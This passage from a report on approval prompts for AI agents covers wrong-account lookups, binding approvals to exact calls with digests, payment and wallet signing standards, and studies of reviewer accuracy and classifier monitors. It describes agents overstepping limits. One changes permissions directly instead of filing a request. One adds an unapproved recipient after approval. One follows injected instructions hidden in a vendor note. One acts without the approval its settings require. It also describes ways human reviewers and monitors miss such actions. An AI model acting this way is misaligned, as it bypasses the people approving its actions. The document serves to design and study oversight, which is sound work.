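With only one customer of that name, agents also completed 66 percent of the tasks. The complete lookup removed most of the wrong changes, but agents then read both accounts to tell them apart and repeated some of what they found. Hiding part of the house number mostly stopped this. However, in about two-thirds of the conversations the researchers could check, the agent revealed the other person's street name when it asked the customer which address was theirs.

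The last row shows the street check. When two accounts fit, the shop's server returns an error requiring the street address, and the agent asks the customer for it. The server compares the answer with both accounts and returns only the one that matches. A truthful customer who knows their street can't reach the wrong account, so the two zeros follow from the design. The experiment also showed that the check hardly ever got in the way. The matching rule was lenient and accepted any answer with the right house number and the first word of the street name.

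Zhao and colleagues also ran two of the newest models on 40 tasks each. With the first-match lookup, Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7. Neither model changed a wrong account with the complete lookup or the street check. But with the complete lookup, Opus 5.5 finished only 17 of the 40 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol only 19, compared with 35 and 29 with the street check.

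The simulated customers never lied or forgot their address, and the researchers set up the matching names themselves. They didn't measure how often names match in real shops. They surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return a single match where several may fit, three of them in benchmarks. Many more return a limited number of records without indicating that others exist. Among tools made for agents, 85 did this, about two in five of those with a limit. In 73 of these, the underlying service reported that there were more records, but the tool dropped that information. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, so they would show both Danas, but a user who searched for "test" would see a short list with no sign of the other matches.

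### What the confirmation can show

A confirmation prompt can list another match only if the lookup returned it. If the address book works like the shop's tool and returns only the Larkfield Dana, the "Also found" line stays empty.

The program that builds the prompt therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's search. It can search for the name again with a tool that returns every match, or at least the number of matches. If no such tool exists, the program can add a warning that the address book returns only the first match, though users will soon ignore a warning that appears on every email.

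For the two Danas, a check like the street check would run earlier, when the agent looks up the address. Searching the address book for "Dana Lee" would return an error because two people match, and the agent would have to supply a company. If the user's request was "Email the contract to Dana at Northgate", the software already has the company and needn't interrupt. The second fact has to come from the user's own words. A company is much easier to guess than a street address, and an agent that fills in "Larkfield" because it saw the name in an old email will get a perfect match, possibly for the wrong Dana.

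### Shared, unknown and mistaken facts

The second fact must differ between the candidates, like the answer to a recall question. A bank's name check catches a mistyped account number, but if a payer picks the account of the wrong Dana Lee, the name matches and the bank approves the payment. A street address would not distinguish a father and son who share a name and a house.

Some users don't know the second fact. In the original retail tasks, two-thirds of the customers' instructions contained only a name and a zip code. Under the complete lookup, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never changed the wrong account for these customers, but they completed only 2 and 9 of 40 tasks, respectively. When a task failed, they had usually asked for an email address that the customer didn't have. The earlier agents finished more tasks but made more mistakes. In 67 conversations, they questioned the account and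 then changed the wrong one. In 36 of those, the simulated customer had confirmed the agent's choice, much as people do with a yes/no prompt.

The comparison also fails when both facts come from the same wrong source. A fraudster posing as a bank adviser could give the victim both an account number and the account holder's name, and the bank would report a match. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Anti-fraud tool Confirmation of Payee expanded to hundreds of more firms*, losses from payments that people were tricked into making exceeded £213 million in the first half of 2024, when the UK's name check was already well established. In France, fraud that manipulated the payer reached €516 million in 2025, a little over 40 percent of all payment fraud, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The French check began only that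 October, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it works.

An ordinary mistaken request passes the check in the same way. If a user wrongly believes that the contract is for Dana at Northgate, when it is for her colleague, the two facts they supply agree with each other and with the address book.

A lookup that checks a detail also returns the account to anyone who knows that detail. A neighbour knows the customer's name, zip code and street, so, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a real shop would still need to verify who is asking. The street check also controls only which account the lookup returns. An agent that already has the wrong account's ID, perhaps from an earlier conversation, can still use it in the call that acts on the account, unless the software repeats the comparison on that call.

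## Tying the approval to the exact action that runs

A prompt can show the right address in full and still fail to protect the user if the agent then runs a different action. Suppose the agent has found the right Dana. The prompt shows dana.lee@northgate.example, and the user checks it and approves. The agent then sends the email with a second recipient added, so it also goes to someone the user didn't approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that the action an agent executes can differ from the one its user approved.

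### Freezing the call

To prevent this, the software around the model copies the proposed call, including the tool's name and all its arguments, into a record that the agent can't edit. It then builds the confirmation prompt from that record with a fixed template. Hossain and colleagues make this a design principle and add that the system should check again if the arguments change after the review.

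When the user approves, the software stores a digest of the record alongside the approval. A digest is a short string that a standard formula, such as SHA-256, computes from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different digest.

```
propose(call):                        # the agent wants to act
    record = canonical(call)          # tool, arguments, account
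    show_user(template(record))       # no text from the model
    if user_approves():
        save_approval(digest(record), expires = now + 10 minutes)

execute(call):                        # just before the call runs
    if take_approval(digest(canonical(call))):
        run(call)
    else:
        propose(call)                 # ask again
```

`canonical` puts the call into one standard form, because a program can write the same arguments in a different order without changing their meaning. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a set of rules for shopping by AI agents, uses the published standard RFC 8785 for this. `take_approval` looks for an unexpired approval with the same digest and deletes it in the same step, so one click can't send two emails.

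| After the user approves the email to Northgate | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Same | The software sends the email |
| The agent adds a second recipient | Different | The software asks again and shows both addresses |
| The agent issues the same call twice | Same, but already used | The software asks again |
| A colleague saves a new draft under the attachment's file name | Same, if the record holds only the file name | The software sends a contract the user hasn't approved |

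The second prompt should mark what changed, for example "Added since you approved: sam@larkfield.example". Otherwise it looks like a repeat of the first one, and the user may click without reading it.

The last row of the table shows that the record needs more than the arguments as the agent wrote them, because a file name, a contact number or a mailing list can stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. The record should also hold a digest of the file's contents, the full email address and, for a deletion, the IDs saved from the preview.

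### Running the stored copy

If the same system handles the approval and the action, it can run the frozen record, as Terraform does with a saved plan, so the agent has no chance to send a second version. This also avoids repeat approval prompts. If a model rewrote a small detail, such as the subject line, in 5 percent of 10,000 approved calls a month, approving those calls again at 8 seconds each would take people over an hour.

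Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, gives the example of an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for permission to view a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and when she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only permitted action, submitting one request. Her confirmation expires if unused, and a different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new one. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. After the designated approver agrees, a separate service reads the details from the stored record, checks that Emily is still eligible, and grants the access.

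As with Terraform, the agent's credentials must not let it bypass the check. In the test that prompted Biometric Update's article, an assistant that was supposed to file access requests tried to change the permission directly. The agent must also be unable to press its own approve button. For risky actions, the article recommends a confirmation the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

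A bank and its customer use separate machines, so they can't rely on one stored record. EU law requires them to link the approval to the payment instead. When a customer pays online, the bank usually has to confirm their identity with two kinds of proof, such as their phone and a fingerprint, which produce an authentication code. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, adds four requirements known as dynamic linking:

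- The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The law does not require a particular technology. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. In a typical design, the bank's app computes the code from the amount, the payee's account number and a secret key on the phone. The bank repeats the computation for the transfer it is about to make. If somebody has changed the account number in between, the results differ and the bank refuses the payment.

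The law also requires banks to protect the information on the payer's screen at every stage, as well as the code, but it can't make anyone read that information. The European Banking Authority's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* concerns banks that send the payment details and the code in one text message. The payer is supposed to check the message, but someone in a hurry can copy the six-digit code without reading the payment details.

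For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Read literally, this rule would not catch amounts swapped between payees. If a batch pays €900 to Northgate and €100 to Larkfield, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees. A digest of the whole file would catch the swap. A question to the European Banking Authority concerns a different problem, that a batch may contain thousands of account numbers. A digest of such a list is easy to compute, but nobody will read the list before approving.

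Dynamic linking also covers only the amount and the payee, so a bank could change the payment's reference text without invalidating the code. That may be fine for a transfer, where the money is what matters. The approval for the email to Dana also has to cover the text and the attachment, or it would still be valid if the agent replaced the contract.

### Clear signing in cryptocurrency wallets

Cryptocurrency has the opposite problem. A user approves a payment on Ethereum by signing the transaction with a secret key, and the signature covers every byte, so nobody can alter the transaction afterwards without invalidating it. But the user often can't read what they are signing. This invented transaction, with line breaks added, sends 250 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar:

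```
a9059cbb
0000000000000000000000007b21c9e45d08fa361e94b7c082d5a61f3c70e94b
000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000ee6b280
```

The first line selects the function "transfer", the second holds the recipient's address, and the third is the amount in millionths of a dollar, written in hexadecimal. The data is exact and complete, but almost useless to a person. Approving it anyway is called blind signing. Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement, that blind signing has contributed to billions of dollars in losses, including those from the hack of the exchange Bybit.

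With clear signing, the wallet decodes the same bytes and displays something like "Send 250 USDC to 0x7b21c9e45d08fa361e94b7c082d5a61f3c70e94b". The hardware wallet maker Ledger says this adds a layer of display, which the signing device itself verifies, and never modifies the transaction.

To decode a transaction, the wallet has to know what each number means to the contract, the program that will receive it. ERC-7730 is a standard format for supplying that information. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a guide on Ethereum's website, describes a single file with three sections, called a descriptor.

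| Section | What it holds | In the USDC example |
|---|---|---|
| `context` | The network and address of the contract that the descriptor applies to | The USDC contract on Ethereum |
| `metadata` | The project's name and reusable constants | "USDC" |
| `display` | Labels and formats for each function's fields | "transfer" becomes "Send"; the second field is an amount with six decimal places |

The wallet fetches the descriptor from a shared registry when the user is about to sign. Because the descriptor is separate from the contract, developers can add one to an existing contract.

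Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023, and on 12 May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation launched it as an open standard and took over as steward of the registry. WalletConnect, MetaMask and the hardware wallet maker Trezor took part, and WalletConnect reports that the format is live and the registry is operating. Most users may still not see readable transactions. Bruikman was still urging wallets to add support and developers to write descriptors, and gave no figure for how many had. The research firm Four Pillars lists coverage and the incentives to adopt the format among its open questions.

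Anyone can submit a descriptor, and a mislabelled field would make the wallet show a false description while the signature remained valid. A second standard, ERC-8176, lets independent reviewers vouch for a descriptor's accuracy, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Clear signing also doesn't stop address poisoning if the wallet decodes the recipient correctly but then shortens the address.

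### Signed mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) combines readable approvals with digests. Google announced it in September 2025, and its standardisation is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's designers think it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in text that an agent reads take over its behaviour. The protocol's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

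AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, version 0.2 of the specification, defines two signed records. The Checkout Mandate authorises a particular purchase, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment for it. When the user is present, AP2's *Flow Examples* gives these steps:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a checkout with its own digital signature.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved.
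3. The trusted surface displays the mandates. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that supplies the payment credentials, which checks it and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current cart before taking the money.

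AP2's example *Checkout Mandate* is for a pair of gold sneakers at $199. It contains a digest of the shop's signed checkout, which covers the shoe, the size, the price and the return policy. The *Payment Mandate* contains the same digest along with the shop, the amount and the card. If the price went up to $219, the shop would have to create a new checkout with a different digest, and the signed mandates would no longer match it. The agent can't sign new ones because it has no access to the trusted surface's key.

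AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. In that case, the user signs a set of limits, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. In the sneaker example, the agent may buy one pair of that model from one named shop for at most $200 within the next hour. The shop checks the purchase against the limits, but the approval no longer fixes the exact action within them. If the user expected to pay $150, a price of $199 would still pass. Because the limits depend on what the agent understood, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back to the user what it thinks it should buy.

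Purchases that continue for months are harder to tie to an approval, because every company involved has to know how much of the budget remains. EMVCo, which maintains the EMV card standards, published a draft framework for card payments by agents, with comments due by 30 September 2026. The draft proposes a shared service to track what the consumer authorised.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* suggests that the same model could work outside payments. For the email to Dana, a company would need its own mail program to refuse to send any message without a matching mandate, since the recipient's mail server won't check for one.

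### Limits of a matching digest

A matching digest shows that the call hasn't changed since the user approved it, but not that the user understood it. If the template adds a customer's name beside a random ID, the approval record should include that name too, so the software asks for approval again if the name changes before the deletion runs.

The template itself can mislead the user. If an email template shows the "To" line but leaves out blind copies, the user can approve a hidden recipient without knowing it. The digest still matches because the hidden recipient was there from the start. In a similar case, AP2 says that a shop must treat the check as failed if it finds a limit it doesn't recognise in a mandate. A template could likewise refuse any call with a field it can't display.

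A person and a program can also interpret the same amount in different units. AP2 defines the upper limit on a payment as a whole number of cents, yet one of its samples gives the limit as 100.50. A person would read that as about a hundred dollars, while a program that follows the definition would treat it as about one dollar or reject it.

The screen and the signed record may also come from separate data. In one AP2 example, the agent supplies a block of text for the confirmation screen ("USD 150.00", for one Holland Lop rabbit) and, separately, the mandates the user will sign, which give the amount as 15000 cents. No step in the example compares the two. A trusted surface should build its screen from the mandates, or refuse to sign if the text differs from them.

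None of this helps when the prompt accurately shows the wrong target. If the agent picks the Dana at Larkfield, the frozen record, the prompt and the email all contain the Larkfield address, and every digest matches. Whether the user objects depends on k × a, as before. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the exact arguments still approved 43 percent of the unsafe requests. If the agent notices its mistake and changes the address to Northgate, the digest no longer matches, and the software asks the user to approve the correction.

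## Approval prompts in AI agents: what they show and how well reviewers do

Freezing an approved call prevents later changes, but the user still has to notice if the call was wrong from the start. How often users notice depends on what the agent's prompt shows and how carefully they read it.

### What current agents display

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that many agents use to connect to other software. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July 2026 revision, recommends that the user's program show a tool's inputs before calling it and ask for confirmation on sensitive operations. The stated reason is to prevent data leaks, but showing the inputs would also reveal a wrong address. The standard prescribes no particular interface, so a product that only asks "Allow Mail to send a message?" can still use MCP.

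Listing a tool's inputs doesn't always show the user a target they can recognise. In the standard's example, a shop's server creates a basket and returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the agent passes along in later calls. A prompt that lists the inputs of "add item" would show this handle, which would mean little to the user. Tool names are readable but unique only within one server. If a company connects its European and American databases as two servers, both may offer a tool called `delete_customer`. The standard recommends adding a server identifier to the tool name, but warns that server names may clash too.

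The same revision lets a tool pause mid-call to get a confirmation or a missing value from the user, according to a Model Context Protocol release post (2026). An address book tool that finds two matches for "Dana" could prompt the user with "Which company does Dana work for?", even if the agent hasn't noticed the second match.

The table describes the prompts of four products. The entries for Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins (which connect Microsoft's assistant to other services) date from 2025, and these products change often.

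| Product | What the user sees before an action |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Exact arguments: the shell command, or the lines an edit would change |
| Codex | Exact arguments, often with a reason written by the model |
| ChatGPT with connected tools | A label, with the full input in a panel the user can open in developer mode |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins | A summary written by the plugin's developer, who can choose to include the values |

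An approval prompt can show the exact command without showing its target. If an agent writes deletion code to a file and then runs `python cleanup.py`, the prompt shows the whole command but not which database it affects or how many customers' records it would delete. The user would need to see the file's contents or, better, a preview of the records to be deleted.

Claude Code limits approvals for future actions by offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that option would allow, according to Anthropic's documentation.

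### When agents ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined when five commercial agents ask for approval and who decides. In May and June 2026, they gave the agents access to a test Gmail account or a folder of files and tried tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the permission to see whether the agent lost access.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Codex also asked by default, but users could let a language model review the actions instead. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

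The Claude chatbot offered the permission settings "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the logged call contained `approvalRequired: false`. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic. This did little harm because a draft is easy to discard, but someone who has chosen "Needs approval" will assume that the agent has done nothing until a prompt appears.

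Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for permission before deleting files in a folder. The prompt suggested that the permission would end with the task, but it remained active in the old session, and the researchers found no way to revoke it in the app. A prompt can therefore name the right folder and still mislead the user about how long the approval lasts.

Michael and Roesner tried only a few tasks and couldn't see the products' internal rules, so the walkthrough shows that these behaviours occur but not how often.

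### Four interfaces compared

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters by showing 80 volunteers requests from an agent handling email, shared documents or purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were harmless, and the other half broke the user's instructions.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A more detailed version added the exact arguments. The log version also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in chronological order. The last version contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect in a sentence above the buttons.

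| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The main comparison was between the last two rows, because both interfaces contain the same facts. After adjustment for differences such as task type, organising the facts by consequence cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero.

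Showing exact arguments is the closest match to the designs in this report, and it cut unsafe approvals by 11.7 points compared with the conventional prompt. A rough interval that treats all 240 decisions as independent runs from about 1 point worse to 24 points better. The real uncertainty is larger because each person made several decisions. The 22.5-point gap between the conventional prompt and the log is much harder to explain by chance.

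The paper's main example shows why exact arguments can fall short. A user asks the agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent fill report.csv with the individual invoice lines instead. The agent then requests approval to email that file. The auditor's address is correct, the user has allowed email, and the file name looks ordinary.

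This is the wrong-content error, which no display of the target can reveal because the target is correct. A user who typed the auditor's company from memory would still pass the check, and the file's digest would match. The consequence version warns the user, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." To produce this warning, the software has to record which files the agent read before it wrote each new one.

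In two-thirds of the unsafe requests, the problem was visible only from earlier steps, as in the auditor example. If each interface had the same mix, 40 of its 120 unsafe requests had a fault visible in the call itself. People who saw only the exact arguments refused 68 unsafe requests, so they must have refused at least 28 (35 percent) of the 80 whose fault was not visible in the call. They refused 10 percent of harmless requests. Something else in the scenarios probably made the unsafe requests look suspicious, and a real agent's mistakes may not come with such clues.

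The exact percentages are uncertain because the volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, and because the researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance and so describe it as exploratory. The steady fall from the first row to the last is still the best available evidence that more informative prompts help people review agents' actions.

Hossain and colleagues mention that in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026), an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's history faster also raised their false confidence. In their own study, people decided about 5 seconds faster with the consequence version than with the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. But the summary above the buttons was always correct, and the researchers say the next study should show people wrong summaries and count how many they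 catch.

### When bad requests are rare

Half of the study's requests were bad, while real users see mostly harmless ones and refuse very few. Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 500 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 percent of requests. But reviewers who are reluctant to refuse catch fewer bad requests, even when they read every prompt, as a simple model from signal detection theory can show.

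Suppose each request makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Bad requests cause more suspicion on average, but both kinds vary along a bell curve of the same width. The reviewer refuses any request above a threshold c. Let δ be the distance between the two averages, with c and δ both in standard deviations and c measured from the average harmless request. Then

harmless requests refused = 1 − Φ(c)

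bad requests refused = 1 − Φ(c − δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With the conventional prompt, people refused 8.3 percent of harmless requests, which puts c at 1.38. They refused 45 percent of bad ones, which puts δ at 1.26. If the same people became reluctant enough to refuse only 3 percent of harmless requests, c would rise to 1.88, and they would catch 27 percent of bad ones.

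| Interface | Catch rate in the study | δ | Catch rate at 3% refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45% | 1.26 | 27% |
| Exact arguments | 57% | 1.45 | 33% |
| Instructions and log | 68% | 1.60 | 39% |
| Organised by consequence | 76% | 1.77 | 46% |

The order stays the same, but every catch rate drops by at least 18 points. In a month with 10,000 requests, of which 20 are bad, reviewers would catch about 9 with the consequence version and about 5 with the conventional prompt. At the study's median times, the consequence version would add 47 hours of reading, or about 12 hours for each additional error caught. Few companies would spend that much time to check every action, but it could be worthwhile for the small number of actions that send contracts or delete customers.

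Approval prompts rely on people continuing to read them. To test whether they do, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

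This looks like habituation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. People who reach their fiftieth prompt may be the ones who click fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts, which is another reason to want an independent replication. Hossain and colleagues cite older research that points the same way, a 2010 field experiment in which Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar ones.

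The result gives a rough estimate of a, the chance that a user looks closely enough to notice a problem. Most developers who read a clearly dangerous command would presumably recognise it, so k is close to 1 and a is about 0.14. The earlier example of a client's email domain used invented values of 0.6 for a and 0.9 for k, which gave a catch rate of 54 percent. With a at 0.14, the same prompt would catch about 12 percent. If 200 of 10,000 emails were going to the wrong person, it would stop about 24 of them instead of 108.

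People pay more attention to some dialogs than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Plans appear less often and arrive while the user is still deciding how to do the work, so a rejection is often just a request to do it differently. The rejection rate suggests that people engage with a question when their answer affects the result, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

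Many users also skip some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

### Letting software choose what to ask about

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second language model that checks each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 percent.

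An earlier test on real actions was less favourable. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

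The classifier has particular difficulty catching wrong targets because it doesn't receive search results. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's calls, to protect it from hidden instructions. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up. It also couldn't detect that the address book contains two people named Dana.

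Auto mode has a rule for guessed targets. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant a different job or the matched job may belong to someone else. Applied strictly, the rule would also block an email to the right Dana, since the user's request contains neither Dana's address. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for wrong targets.

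A classifier can still make human review more effective by raising the share of bad requests that reviewers see. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 20 bad ones, a classifier with Anthropic's rates would flag about 40 harmless requests and 17 bad ones. If the user saw only those 57, almost a third would be bad, which is much closer to the conditions of the four-interface study. Spending a full minute on each would take the user less than an hour a month. Auto mode instead usually returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for another route. Auto mode goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

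Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour for the software behind their consequence sentence. In a test, their monitor found 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and marked the other 6 as undecided for lack of evidence. They propose sending undecided cases to a person with a note on what is missing. When the monitor blocked actions by itself, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also finished four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The researchers wrote the test cases, and the agents used small models, so real systems may behave differently.

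### How often to ask during a long task

An agent on a multi-step task could ask for approval after each step or only at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. Most checked the final result. If it was wrong, they reviewed the history from the beginning, corrected the first bad step and waited while the agent redid the rest.

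The researchers turned this routine into a formula. If the user has verified step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P₀ × B(j) + Σ Pₘ × (Dₘ + Rₘ + B(m − 1))

- C is the time a check takes.
- P₀ is the chance that every step since i is correct.
- Pₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j.
- Dₘ is the time the user needs to find and correct that error.
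- Rₘ is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
- B(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end.

A program works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that give the shortest total time. The longest of the researchers' tasks has 16 steps, each with a 93 percent chance of success, so the chance of completing the whole run without a mistake is 0.93^16, or 31 percent. A user who checks only at the end would find a mistake about two times in three.

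Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people with simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Intermediate checks saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but made tasks 4.5 percent slower when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

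Each participant saw an error in six of seven trials, more often than the researchers' own success rates would produce. Intermediate checks save less time when agents are more reliable. If each step succeeded 99 percent of the time, 85 percent of 16-step runs would contain no error, and most checks would only add to the total time.

The finding about early errors applies to choosing a target. If the agent picks the wrong Dana at the start and then writes a letter that mentions Larkfield's previous orders, it has to redo everything after the lookup. Confirming the address right after the lookup would avoid the wasted work.

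But the formula counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. Its checks also come after a step has run, which is too late to stop an email. Zhou and colleagues note that their model leaves out harms such as emails sent to the wrong recipient and permanently deleted files. They suggest exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is.

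### Undo instead of confirmation

The evidence on habituation strengthens the case that Norman and the MIT course text make for undo. Undo takes no effort when the action was right, and people decide after they have seen the result, when a mistake is often easier to recognise.

In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review the changes in the project's version history. However, commands such as `git reset --hard` discard uncommitted changes, so Anthropic gives the classifier the project's current status before such commands, which shows what they would discard.

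The choice between undo and a prompt depends on how much time errors take up, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calendar entries a month and 200 of them are wrong. With undo alone, users notice 160 in time and spend a minute fixing each, while the other 40 take ten minutes each, for a total of a little over 9 hours. An 8-second prompt that catches half of the errors takes 22 hours to answer, and the 100 errors it misses take another 17 hours, so undo is much better here.

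Now suppose the agent sends 10,000 contracts that can't be recalled, and each of the 200 that go to the wrong person takes ten hours of apologies and legal work. A prompt that catches only 12 percent of these errors still prevents 24 of them, which saves 240 hours, while answering it takes 22 hours. A weak confirmation can therefore be worthwhile if an action can't be undone and its errors take a lot of work to deal with.

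Drafts, delayed sending and trash folders give the user time to reverse an otherwise permanent action, but the user still has to notice the mistake. If an agent moves 1,204 customers to a trash folder that empties after 30 days, the user may still believe that the folder contains 40 dummy entries. A count in the confirmation message, such as "1,204 customers moved to trash", gives the user a reason to check the folder before it empties.
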